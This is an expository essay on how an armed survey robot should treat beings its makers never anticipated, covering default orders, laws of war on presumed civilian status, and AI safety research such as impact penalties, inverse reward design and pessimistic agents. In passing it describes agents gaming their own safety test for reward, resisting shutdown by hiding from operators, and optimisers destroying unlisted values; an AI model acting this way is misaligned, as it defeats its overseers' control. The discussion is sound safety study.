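| Signalling creature | Charging bear | May fire | May fire |
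| Drifting vehicle with a human inside | Unknown | May fire | Must hold fire |
| Drifting vehicle with a human inside | Debris on course to hit the station | May fire | May fire |
| Drifting vehicle with a human inside | Crewed vehicle | Must hold fire | Must hold fire |

In this table, the orders give different results only when the software reports "unknown", which a closed-set classifier never does. But the restrictive order also helps with some wrong labels. If the software calls the creature "clutter" or "bear, standing still", the robot must hold fire because neither is on the target list. In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters, the detector caught 5 of 12 new beings. The restrictive order protects those five, and it protects the seven it missed unless their wrong label is a listed target. The permissive order protects a new being only if the robot mistakes it for a human.

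### The closed-world assumption

In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, which many databases and planning programs rely on. If the program can't prove a simple statement A from its database DB, it treats A as false:

if DB ⊬ A, then assume ¬A

If a railway timetable shows no train at 3 a.m., a passenger can conclude that there isn't one, because the railway has listed all its trains. Nobody has a complete list of the beings near the station, so a being's absence from a list doesn't show that it isn't there.

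Under the permissive order, the robot can't prove that the signalling creature is human, so it concludes that the creature isn't, and it may fire. Under the restrictive order, it can't prove that the creature is a target, so it concludes that the creature isn't one and holds fire. The operators can therefore keep the closed-world assumption as long as they word the order so that the robot holds fire when it can't classify a creature.

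This arrangement is easy to spoil by accident. Suppose the operators broaden "charging bears" to "charging animals", and a programmer defines an animal as anything that moves by itself and isn't human. A crew member in a sealed suit then runs to the robot for help. The robot can't prove that she is human, so it classes her as an animal, and because she is running straight at it, it classes her as a target. The order still looks restrictive, but it now contains a permissive rule. To prevent this, the operators should check that the robot needs evidence for every condition on the target list, and that its failure to recognise something never satisfies a condition by itself.

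### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security experts settled on the restrictive default long ago. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers, including one they called fail-safe defaults. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* quotes its main instruction, "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A computer that follows this principle opens a file only if a rule grants the user access.

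Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that the designers of a large system will not think carefully enough about some of the objects in it. They also pointed out that if the system wrongly refuses access, a user complains and somebody fixes it, but if it wrongly grants access, normal use may never reveal the error. A robot at the station that refuses to clear a harmless obstruction will stand in front of it until the crew come to see what is wrong. A robot that shoots the signalling creature may log "charging bear", and an operator reading the log will see nothing unusual. The operators will therefore find gaps in a list of targets much sooner than gaps in a list of protected beings.

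The comparison with files fails because refusing to use force can do more harm than refusing access to a file. A user who can't open a file can usually ask again tomorrow, but a crew member facing a charging animal needs help immediately. Which default is fail-safe depends on which failure does more harm. For example, a door lock that stays shut when the power fails keeps thieves out, but it could also trap people in a fire, so emergency exits have to open from the inside without a key.

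### The list of targets

A restrictive order still needs someone to define the legitimate targets. The law of armed conflict already works this way. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, an army may directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Lawyers argue about what these categories cover. The US Department of Defense counts people who "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to fight as taking a direct part in hostilities. Critics in Congress called this definition a "global outlier", according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a report in an American journal of international law. An army could widen such a category until its restrictive rule permitted almost as much as a permissive one.

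Even so, targets are easier for the operators to define than protected beings. The operators can write down their reasons for wanting to shoot particular things, but nobody can list every being that might turn up.

Operators who list the kinds of animal a robot may shoot may leave out dangers they don't know about. If the list contains only charging bears, the robot may not shoot an unknown predator that is about to kill someone. A list of kinds therefore does not meet the objection that a broad default leaves the crew undefended. An exception based on conduct, such as the earlier one for an attacker of any kind, does better. The robot can track an unknown animal's position and speed without identifying it, but is much less able to tell whether the animal is attacking, fleeing from something else or running up to greet someone. The operators no longer have to list kinds in advance, but they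 do have to define what counts as an attack by a being whose body is unlike any they have seen.

Another objection is that a robot that must spare everything unfamiliar might be unable to do its work. The detector in the earlier example raised about 500 false alarms in 10,000 encounters. However, the default applies only to lethal force, so the robot can still drive around whatever it doesn't recognise. Suppose it needs the gun in 10 of the 10,000 encounters. If the false alarms fell at random, they would block about one needed shot in every 20,000 encounters. The true rate would be higher, because a bear in fog is both harder to recognise and more likely to come close before anyone sees it. Insects are a known kind, so the operators can decide about them in advance and add an entry that lets the robot clean them off its lenses.

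The objection that the ban would paralyze the robot is much stronger if the ban covers every act that might kill something, such as driving over moss or switching on a light.

### A test that may only say "don't know"

Yudkowsky, whose argument about the word "person" came up earlier, proposed a test in 2008 that errs only on the side of caution. It was meant for computations inside an AI. An AI that tries to predict people's behaviour might build models so detailed that the models are people themselves, then delete them when it has finished. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, describes a check that could prevent this. It examines a computation and returns either "don't know" or "definitely not a person". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless computations, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a person. If N(x) is the answer for x, the requirement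 is

if N(x) = "definitely not a person", then x is not a person

A "don't know" answer doesn't have to imply anything, so the designers don't need a theory of what makes something a person. They only need a reliable way to identify some things that aren't persons. A test could easily meet this requirement by clearing rocks as non-persons and answering "don't know" about everything else. Yudkowsky objects that nobody could build a working AI out of the computations such a test would clear.

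This objection matters less at the station. The robot hardly ever needs its gun, so a test that let it shoot only rocks, ice and the crew's own equipment would barely slow the survey. The one-sided requirement also applies here. If the robot holds fire whenever the answer is "don't know", the operators can start with a short list of things that are definitely not persons and lengthen it as they learn more. A charging bear might stay in the "don't know" group forever, but the robot would still shoot it under the exception for attackers.

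A programmer can, at least in principle, inspect every step of a computation before running it, and might prove that a very simple one can't be a person. A robot can't get the same guarantee about a target, because it sees the target only from the outside and often from far away. A photograph can't prove that a drifting object has nobody inside, so the rule can make killing someone rare but can't rule it out.

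Rare mistakes also accumulate. A practical version would probably use many tests, from quick ones to elaborate ones, and clear anything that passed any of them. That is harmless if no test ever clears a person. But suppose that each of 20 tests wrongly clears 1% of persons, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them clears a given person is then

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The operators could require several tests to agree before the robot fires, but tests that use the same camera are likely to make the same mistake.

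Yudkowsky expects an AI to face pressure to find loopholes in the test, because the most accurate model of a person may be one the test should block. A survey robot would face similar pressure if its makers rewarded it for finishing on time and let it adjust the test, since every "definitely not a person" result would save it a detour. The makers can largely avoid this by keeping the test out of the robot's training.

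A "don't know" answer also has different consequences in the two settings. An AI that can't run one model can often use a cruder one, but a robot that holds fire may let someone die, a risk that Yudkowsky's test doesn't account for.

### The presumption in doubt

Armies have long faced a version of this problem with human beings, since a soldier often can't tell whether a person is a fighter. Under Article 50(1) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, anyone whose status is unclear "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If soldiers doubt whether someone is using such an object to help the enemy's military action, they must presume that nobody is.

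Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the difference between "considered" and "presumed" is deliberate. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol replaced "presumed" with "considered" in Article 50(1), partly to avoid confusion with a presumption about prisoners of war, which a tribunal has time to review. Nasu and Watts read the article as a modest rule against shooting people before checking who they are, under which a soldier who has no doubt that someone is a fighter doesn't have to start by presuming that the person is a civilian. They also point out that Article 52(3) leaves out means of transport and communication facilities, which are not normally used only by civilians.

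Some states have narrowed the rule further. When Britain joined the Protocol, it stated that Article 50(1) applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops (*Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, 1998). Nasu and Watts report that under Norway's military manual, the degree of doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking.

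The United States never joined the Protocol, and its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed, on the grounds that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix military targets with civilians. In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed this position. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* explains that commanders must now presume that "persons or objects" are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack with some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions, but "mere speculation" is not enough. For example, they may not target a man just because he is of military age.

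A former combat soldier and military lawyer, in another post on Articles of War, complained that the new text sets no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) also says that the change created confusion about how to carry it out. The department's general counsel had tried to address the worry about hesitation in advance, writing in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the law still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance".

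None of these rules was written for the signalling creature. Article 50(1) covers doubt about whether a person is a civilian, but not doubt about whether something is a person. The human in the sealed suit could benefit from it, but the creature couldn't until somebody had decided that it was a person. Article 52(3) doesn't help with the drifting object either, because nobody knows what people normally use it for, and Nasu and Watts's reading excludes it if it turns out to be a vehicle.

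The new American Manual's presumption of protection might cover an unknown being by accident. It applies to "persons or objects", and lawyers would have to classify the being as one or the other, so the being would start out protected either way. Nasu and Watts criticise the Manual for not limiting the presumption to cases of doubt. A rule for unanticipated categories needs that breadth, although the Manual's own examples of protected objects are ordinary ones, such as houses and schools.

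Someone also has to gather the information that would confirm or overcome a presumption. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that US Central Command fought in early 2025 to keep the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm, warning of an "increased risk of target misidentification" without them. The defense secretary cut the program to a handful of people anyway. After American strikes killed hundreds of civilians in Iran and Yemen, officials were considering a partial revival.

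### When to hold fire

The British statement and the Norwegian manual both weigh doubt against danger, and the operators can do the same with numbers. Let p be the chance that the being belongs to the protected class, and W the cost of killing it wrongly. Let t be the chance that holding fire costs a life, and D the cost of that death. If the robot fires, the expected cost is p × W. If it holds fire, the expected cost is t × D. It should therefore hold fire when

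pW > tD

In the table below, D is 1 and the other costs are relative to it.

| Chance it is protected (p) | Cost of killing it wrongly (W) | Chance that holding fire costs a life (t) | pW | tD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Hold fire |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Fire |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Hold fire |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Hold fire |

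The last row might suit operators who fear that killing a stranger would start a war.

The formula answers part of the objection about an undefended crew, because even a cautious robot will fire once the danger is great enough. Nasu and Watts report that an American delegate to the conference that drafted the Protocol said a soldier risking his life could not be expected to give doubtful objects the benefit of a presumption. But if only the robot is in danger, t is close to zero and the robot should hold fire, even if it will be destroyed.

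There are at least two things the formula doesn't settle. One is how to treat a protected attacker. If a human attacks a crew member, p is 1, and with W equal to D the robot would hold fire even at t = 0.99. Operators who want it to defend the crew have to set W lower for an attacker, which means taking a side in the dispute about innocent threats. The other is whether the shot would work. If it removes the danger only with probability s, firing prevents an expected loss of s × t × D, and the robot should hold fire when

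pW > stD

At p = 0.05 and t = 0.20, with equal costs, the robot should fire only if s is above 0.25. A gun that usually stops a bear might have an s well above that, but nobody knows whether it would stop the creature or only anger it.

The US Manual lists similar considerations for commanders, including the risk to civilians from a mistake and the risk to friendly forces. It sets no fixed standard of proof and leaves commanders to weigh these considerations using professional judgment. A robot needs numbers or an equivalent to do this weighing, and there has to be a source for them.

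### Where the robot gets its numbers

For a familiar kind, the robot can estimate p from its labels. If P(k) is the probability that its classifier gives to label k, and qₖ is the chance that a thing of kind k is protected, then

p = Σₖ P(k) qₖ

In the earlier example, the classifier gave the signalling creature an 11.4% probability of being human. If only humans are protected, p is 0.114. If t is 0.05 and the costs are equal, the robot holds fire because p exceeds t.

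Suppose, as before, that the creature's features are twice as pronounced and all the raw scores double. The probability of "human" falls to 1.8%, and so does p. Because 0.018 is less than 0.05, the robot now fires, even though the creature only looks stranger and the robot has no evidence that it is less likely to deserve protection. With an unanticipated kind, the robot takes p from whatever class it has assigned. It probably takes t and s from that class too, using the behaviour of bears and the effect of bullets on them.

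An extra label for "unknown" helps only if somebody decides how much protection goes with it. Suppose that the classifier gives "unknown" 30% and shrinks the original figures to make room, so "human" drops to about 8%. If q is the chance that an unknown being is protected, then

p = 0.08 + 0.3q

At t = 0.20 with equal costs, the robot fires if q is 0, because p is then 0.08, and holds fire if q is 0.5, because p is then 0.23. There are no records from which to estimate q for kinds that nobody has met, so the operators have to choose it. This amounts to choosing the default, where 0 is permissive and 1 is restrictive. Precautionary tests for sentience can help the operators choose a value in between, but they don't produce one by themselves.

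An adversary could exploit a high q by disguising a target as something unknown. A human raider at the station gains nothing from this, because the order already protects him, but raiders could send a machine disguised as a strange animal. If 20 such machines turn up for every real unknown being, and the operators update q from experience, q falls to 1 in 21, or about 5%, and the real beings lose most of their protection.

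A rule based on conduct works better against disguise, because a disguised machine still has to approach and do something harmful. Once it attacks a crew member, the exception lets the robot fire. If it only steals supplies, the station loses them. Operators guarding something far more dangerous, such as explosives, might not accept that loss. A default that permits lethal force doesn't prevent disguise either, since the raiders would then make their machines look human.

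### Withdrawing, signalling and waiting

Defenders of a broad default often reply that the choice between shooting and letting someone die rarely comes up. The robot can usually back away, signal or wait.

This is true of most of the six encounters. The robot can challenge the human in the suit, blow air at the insects, go around the talking machine and keep its distance from the signalling creature. If the drifting object is 2 km away and moving at one metre per second, the crew have 33 minutes to study it and take shelter on the far side of the station. Only the charging bear leaves no time, and this exception matters because the operators gave the robot a gun for that encounter.

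The hold-fire formula undervalues waiting, since it compares only firing now with never firing. Take the case in which p is 0.05, t is 0.20 and the costs are equal, where the formula tells the robot to fire at an expected cost of 0.05. Suppose that the robot could wait for a minute, at a 1% risk of a death during that minute, and would then know for certain whether the being was protected. If it isn't protected, the robot can fire at no moral cost. If it is, which has a 5% chance, the robot holds fire and accepts the remaining 19% risk. The expected cost is

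0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 ≈ 0.02

Waiting a minute carries less than half the expected harm of firing at once. It remains better as long as the risk during that minute stays below about 4%.

These figures suit a case like a shape in the fog that may be a human or a bear. Watching the signalling creature for a minute won't show whether it is protected, because that depends on a moral decision as well as on facts. But it may show whether the creature is coming closer, which would improve the robot's estimate of t, and it gives the robot time to contact someone with more authority or better judgment.

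Signalling is a standard military precaution. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual*, commanders may verify a target by, for example, summoning a ship to stop, giving it directions from an aircraft, or issuing warnings, because the response can show what the target is. This works between people who know what the signals mean.

Suppose that the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a human stranger is hostile. It shouts "stop", and the stranger keeps walking. If 90% of hostile people would ignore the order but only 10% of harmless ones would, the odds of hostility rise from 1 to 9 to

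(1 × 0.9) : (9 × 0.1) = 1 : 1

The chance that the stranger is hostile is now 50%. But a harmless creature that has never heard English is as likely to ignore the order as a hostile one. If both would ignore it 90% of the time, the odds that the creature is hostile stay at 1 to 9. A robot that applied the human figures would treat the creature's failure to understand as evidence of bad intent. A signal such as a loud noise or a bright light might also frighten the creature into attacking.

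Withdrawing requires the least understanding of the creature. But some predators chase whatever runs from them, and the robot can't withdraw if it is the only thing between the creature and a crew member. In that case, the robot could block the creature's way with its body, which may damage the robot but gives the crew member time to get indoors.

None of this helps if an unknown creature is running towards a crew member from 20 metres away at ten metres per second, because the robot has only two seconds to act. Under the exception for attackers of any kind, it will probably fire, and it may kill a creature that was only running past. The operators can do more to prevent this beforehand than the robot can during the encounter. If they place its sensors to detect the creature 200 metres away, the robot has 20 seconds, long enough to sound a warning and move between them.

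## Agents that act cautiously without a list of what to avoid

Better-placed sensors give the robot time to spare an unfamiliar creature, but the robot also needs a reason to do so. The orders and exceptions described so far provide one only if they are well worded. AI safety researchers have also tried to build caution into the agent itself, so that it is careful with things nobody told it about. Most of these researchers work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximize its score on a reward function.

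### What happens to things the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what a thorough optimiser does to things its reward function omits. In the model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and people are better off whenever any of them rises. The reward function includes only J of them (J < L). All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once the robot has used those up, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

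Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the reward function. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The figures below show one path the website could take if no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward score | True total |
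|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward score rises all the way, while the true total rises at first and then drops below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If diversity were still above its minimum, the website could lower it a little, use the freed attention to raise revenue and score higher, so the process wouldn't have settled. They also show that people's well-being eventually falls below any given level if trading one attribute for another eventually stops being worthwhile and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the result holds whichever attributes the designers mention, as long as they leave something out.

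Suppose the station's robot earns reward for mapping ground and delivering supplies, and its reward function doesn't mention the signalling creature. A creature on a distant ridge is in no danger from this, because its survival doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If it settles on the supply route, sparing it means a 40-minute detour every day, so the robot has a reason to remove it. Under the model's assumptions, all the attributes compete in this way, and the robot keeps optimising until it has nothing left to gain. Few survey robots optimise that far, but the second assumption matters less for killing, since a single shot is enough to reduce the creature's survival to its minimum value.

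A separate ban can block the shot even when firing would earn more reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. It calls a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes and not on how they came about. A ban on killing isn't consequentialist in this sense, because it applies to the act. But it blocks the shot only if the creature belongs to the protected class, so the operators still have to define that class in words.

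Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute omitted from its reward function at its starting value. Any rise in the reward score is then a real gain, but they admit that it is hard to hold many unlisted things constant. In the second, people regularly review the reward function and switch it to whatever they care about most at the time. This works if the robot never destroys anything without raising its score, and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without the first assumption, switching the robot off at once gives the best guarantee. Shooting a creature violates the second assumption, because the creature would be dead before the next review.

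### Penalties for changing the world

Impact penalties are meant to approximate the first remedy. The designer subtracts points from the robot's reward whenever the robot changes the world, without specifying which changes are bad. A large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty, so the robot may break eggs to make an omelette but not break a vase to save a few steps.

The robot has to compare the world with some baseline, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that an obvious choice can backfire. If the baseline is the world at the start, the robot has a reason to prevent any change. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the robot never acted, the robot may undo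 its own good work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward, then puts the vase back, because in the baseline the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

Such agents also need a measure of how far the world has moved from the baseline. A simple measure is whether the agent can still return the world to that baseline. After one irreversible act, such as breaking a vase, it can't, so breaking another 99 vases adds nothing to the penalty. For a robot with a gun, every killing after the first would likewise add nothing. Another measure, relative reachability, calculates how much harder an action has made it to reach each possible state of the world, then averages the results, so breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one.

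Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals, and called the method attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the robot a set of extra goals that it doesn't have to pursue. For an action a in situation s, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is how much the robot could still score on the i-th extra goal, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer divides this by the robot's total ability to achieve the extra goals, multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the ordinary reward.

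The extra goals can be meaningless. Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids, including one in which the agent must reach a square without bumping into a pacing human, who disappears from the grid on any contact. They created the extra goals by giving every possible state of the grid a random score. As few as five such goals were enough to make the agent act carefully, apparently because actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others.

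Killing a stranger counts as a large change in that grid because the human is part of the grid's state. Once the human is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains a human, which makes it less able to achieve almost any random goal.

It may barely count for a survey robot whose makers choose the goals by hand. Suppose the robot has 100 extra goals and can score 10 on each, for a total of 1,000. Two of those goals are filming the signalling creature and following it. The weight λ is 0.67, the default in the experiments.

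| Action | Effect on the extra goals | Penalty | Points subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the creature | Two goals fall from 10 to 0 | 20 | 0.013 |
| Crossing rough ground that drains the battery | All 100 goals fall by 0.3 | 30 | 0.020 |

The robot receives a larger penalty for running down its battery than for killing the creature, because the penalty is based on what the robot can still do and ignores what the creature loses.

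A penalty based on goals chosen by hand is too narrow. Basing it on random goals over everything the robot can perceive would make the creature's death count for more, but that penalty would be too broad. The death of an insect the robot can perceive would also make many states of the world permanently unreachable, so it could count about as much as the creature's.

Rescues raise a different problem. If a bear is charging a crew member and the robot does nothing, she dies. Saving her is a change from that baseline, and because attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses, the robot is penalised for her survival as well as for the bear's death. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so her survival adds nothing to the penalty. Turner and colleagues counted gains too because a robot that avoids being switched off keeps more of its options than one that accepts it,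 and a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding from its operators.

Delayed harm is also easy to miss. The simplest version of their method failed a test in which the agent should leave its own off-switch alone, because it compared acting with doing nothing shortly before the shutdown would have happened. A robot that blocked the creature's burrow could escape most of the penalty in the same way. Both research groups deal with this by simulating later steps. For the burrow, the robot would need to know how long the creature can live without air.

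The designer also has to choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering it until the robot does something useful. In their grids, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, since finishing meant giving up all the extra goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ automatically during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. The guarantee covers the creature's death only if someone counts it as a bad outcome, and a low long-run rate doesn't rule out killing the first creature the robot meets.

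### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An impact penalty makes no use of what the designer was trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted, and keep in mind the settings she was thinking of when she wrote it. They assume that she chose a reward function that works well in those settings:

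P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × V)

Here V is how well the robot would behave, judged by the true reward, if it followed the stated reward in the settings she expected. The number k represents her skill at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible true rewards from the stated one. If two of these would lead to the same behaviour in the expected settings, the robot can't tell from the stated reward which one she meant.

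Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation they call Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, driving on dirt rather than grass where it can. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. She gives the target a reward of +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and she forgets that lava might exist. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot has no terrain labels and sees each square as a list of 50 numbers. A program estimates the designer's reward function from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, so the function's output for lava is arbitrary.

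If the designer's stated reward doesn't mention lava, a robot that takes that reward literally may drive straight through it. A robot that uses inverse reward design considers many possible true rewards, some of which penalise lava heavily, and picks the route whose worst-case reward is highest, so it tends to avoid the lava.

The method performed worse when the reward function relied on a classifier that first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, and the robot's reasoning started from those labels. A similar mistake could endanger the signalling creature if the robot's software labels it "bear" before the robot considers what its operators wanted.

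The method also gives the robot a sensible way to read the original order. The operators knew about bears when they wrote "never use lethal force on a human", and bears were the reason for the gun. If they had wanted the robot never to shoot a bear, they would have written something else, so the omission is evidence that the robot is allowed to shoot one. They hadn't heard of the signalling creature, so not mentioning it isn't evidence either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation, in which "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

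The robot still has to decide how to act given its uncertainty. Suppose it assigns equal probability to its operators valuing the creature's death at +1, 0 or −10, and that shooting the creature would open a shortcut worth 4.

| How the robot fills the gap | Value of the creature's death | Total value of shooting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the reward literally | 0 | 4 | Shoots |
| Averages the possibilities | −3 | 1 | Shoots |
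| Assumes the worst possibility | −10 | −6 | Goes around |

A robot that averages the possible values acts as if it were certain that the death was worth −3. Only the worst-case robot takes full account of its uncertainty. But if the worst value on its list were −3, the total would be 1 and it would shoot too, so its caution still depends on someone having listed a bad enough value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a worst-case robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would keep away from a pot of gold as carefully as from lava. This caution is mostly a strength in a robot deciding whether to fire, since it rarely needs to shoot at anything new. But suppose an unknown creature charges a crew member. If the robot's list of possible rewards includes one under which the creature's death is worse than a human's, the robot will hold fire and let the crew member die,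 however improbable that reward is.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another. If the designer assigns the starting situation zero value under every possible reward, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In Lavaland, a reference point based on the robot's usual behaviour in training worked best, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to vary. At the station, staying put is a good response when a creature blocks the route, but a bad one when a crew member is calling for help.

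*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the earlier expectation that robots would eventually use this kind of uncertainty to ask their designers follow-up questions. Its method assumes little about the true reward, but the robot must start with some beliefs about what that reward could be and be able to update them. The operators' answers will help with questions they have already settled, such as whether the robot may damage a stranger's machine.

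### Assuming the worst about the world

Inverse reward design deals with uncertainty about what people want. A robot can also be unsure what the world is like and what its actions will lead to. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assumes the worst about both. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get after any series of actions. As evidence comes in, the agent updates the probability it assigns to each model.

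Before acting, the agent ranks the models from most to least probable and selects them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then works out how badly each plan could turn out under any of the selected models, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best.

Suppose something blocks the survey robot's route, and the robot has three models. Only the third represents the object as a being that matters, and that model predicts no reward after a shot.

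| What the model says is there | Share of belief | Reward for shooting | Reward for going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| An abandoned machine | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A being that matters | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

If β is 0.95, the first two models are enough, because 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.97. The worst result of shooting is then 0.7, which is better than the 0.6 from going around, so the robot shoots. If β is 0.98, the first two models are not enough, and the robot has to include the third. The worst result of shooting drops to 0, so the robot goes around. A robot that averaged over all three models would expect about 0.77 from shooting and would shoot.

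The third model counts fully or not at all. In the earlier hold-fire formula, a 3% chance that the being is protected makes a small difference whatever the designers decide. Here, that chance has no effect when β is 0.95 but determines the robot's decision when β is 0.98. The designers' choice of β therefore sets how unlikely it must be that a being is protected before the robot ignores the possibility.

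An agent that avoids anything doubtful won't learn much, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that people already know to be safe. The agent hands a decision to the mentor if every plan has a worst result of zero, or if it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter show that, in the long run, the agent asks less and less often and comes to do at least as well as the mentor, but they don't show how long this takes.

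### The theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result applies to any event E that has never happened before, such as "the robot shoots the signalling creature". If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one that makes E happen for the first time. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or tell it that E is bad.

The proof uses an imaginary model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the imaginary model and the true one make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio between the probabilities the agent assigns to them. If β is high enough, the imaginary model stays among those the agent considers. The worst result of causing E is then always zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

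If w is the share of belief that the imaginary model has at the start, the chance that this protection lasts for the agent's whole life is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

Suppose the three shares above are the robot's starting beliefs and the third model is the imaginary one. With β at 0.98, the formula gives a guarantee of 1 − 0.02/0.03, or only about 33%. The third model is on the robot's list today, but the robot can leave it out if its share later falls below 2%. To raise the guarantee to 99%, the operators would need a β of 0.9997. They could also drive the robot themselves for the first few months, which would probably increase its belief in the true model and, with it, the imaginary model's share.

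The agent can't run on a real computer except with very simple sets of models. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption safely because they allow the agent practically every model that a computer could run, which is also why the calculation is out of reach. A real robot might have a few thousand models, all written or learned by people who had never thought of the creature. If every one of them predicts a normal day after the shot, the robot will shoot even if it considers them all. (The station's operators have the same difficulty with contingencies they can't foresee.)

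The guarantee also depends on how finely one describes the event. If the robot shot a charging bear last month, the theorem no longer protects against "the robot kills an animal", which now has a precedent, but it still applies to "the robot kills a creature of this kind", which doesn't. However, a model that singles out such a specific event will usually start with a smaller share of belief, w, and as w shrinks, β has to move closer to 1. If the descriptions are extremely fine, every event is unprecedented, even turning left beside a particular rock at a particular time. A robot cautious enough to avoid all such events would have to ask its mentor about every movement.

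An event in the theorem is a pattern in the robot's own record of observations and actions, such as firing at something that looks and moves in a particular way. Killing something with a mind can't be such an event if a creature with a mind and a creature without one would leave identical records.

The theorem doesn't restrict the mentor. If an operator orders the robot to shoot the creature, doing so is no longer unprecedented, and the robot may shoot the next one on its own. Cohen and Hutter warn against assuming that a cautious agent will simply copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An operator who would fire at a strange animal once in a hundred encounters might therefore train a robot that fires more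 often.

A charging creature can leave the agent without an acceptable plan. One model predicts disaster if the agent fires and another predicts disaster if it doesn't, so the worst-case value of every plan may be zero. The agent then asks the mentor, who may have two seconds to reply. Cohen and Hutter also report that Chris Gaskett tested the most extreme form of worst-case learning in 2003 and found it more harmful than helpful.

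### Limited questions and estimates of harm

A mentor's time is scarce, so it matters how many questions a robot has to ask. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Most theories of learning assume that a program can recover from each mistake, so they let it try everything and add up the mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead multiply together the chances of avoiding disaster in each round. A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster in each encounter has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

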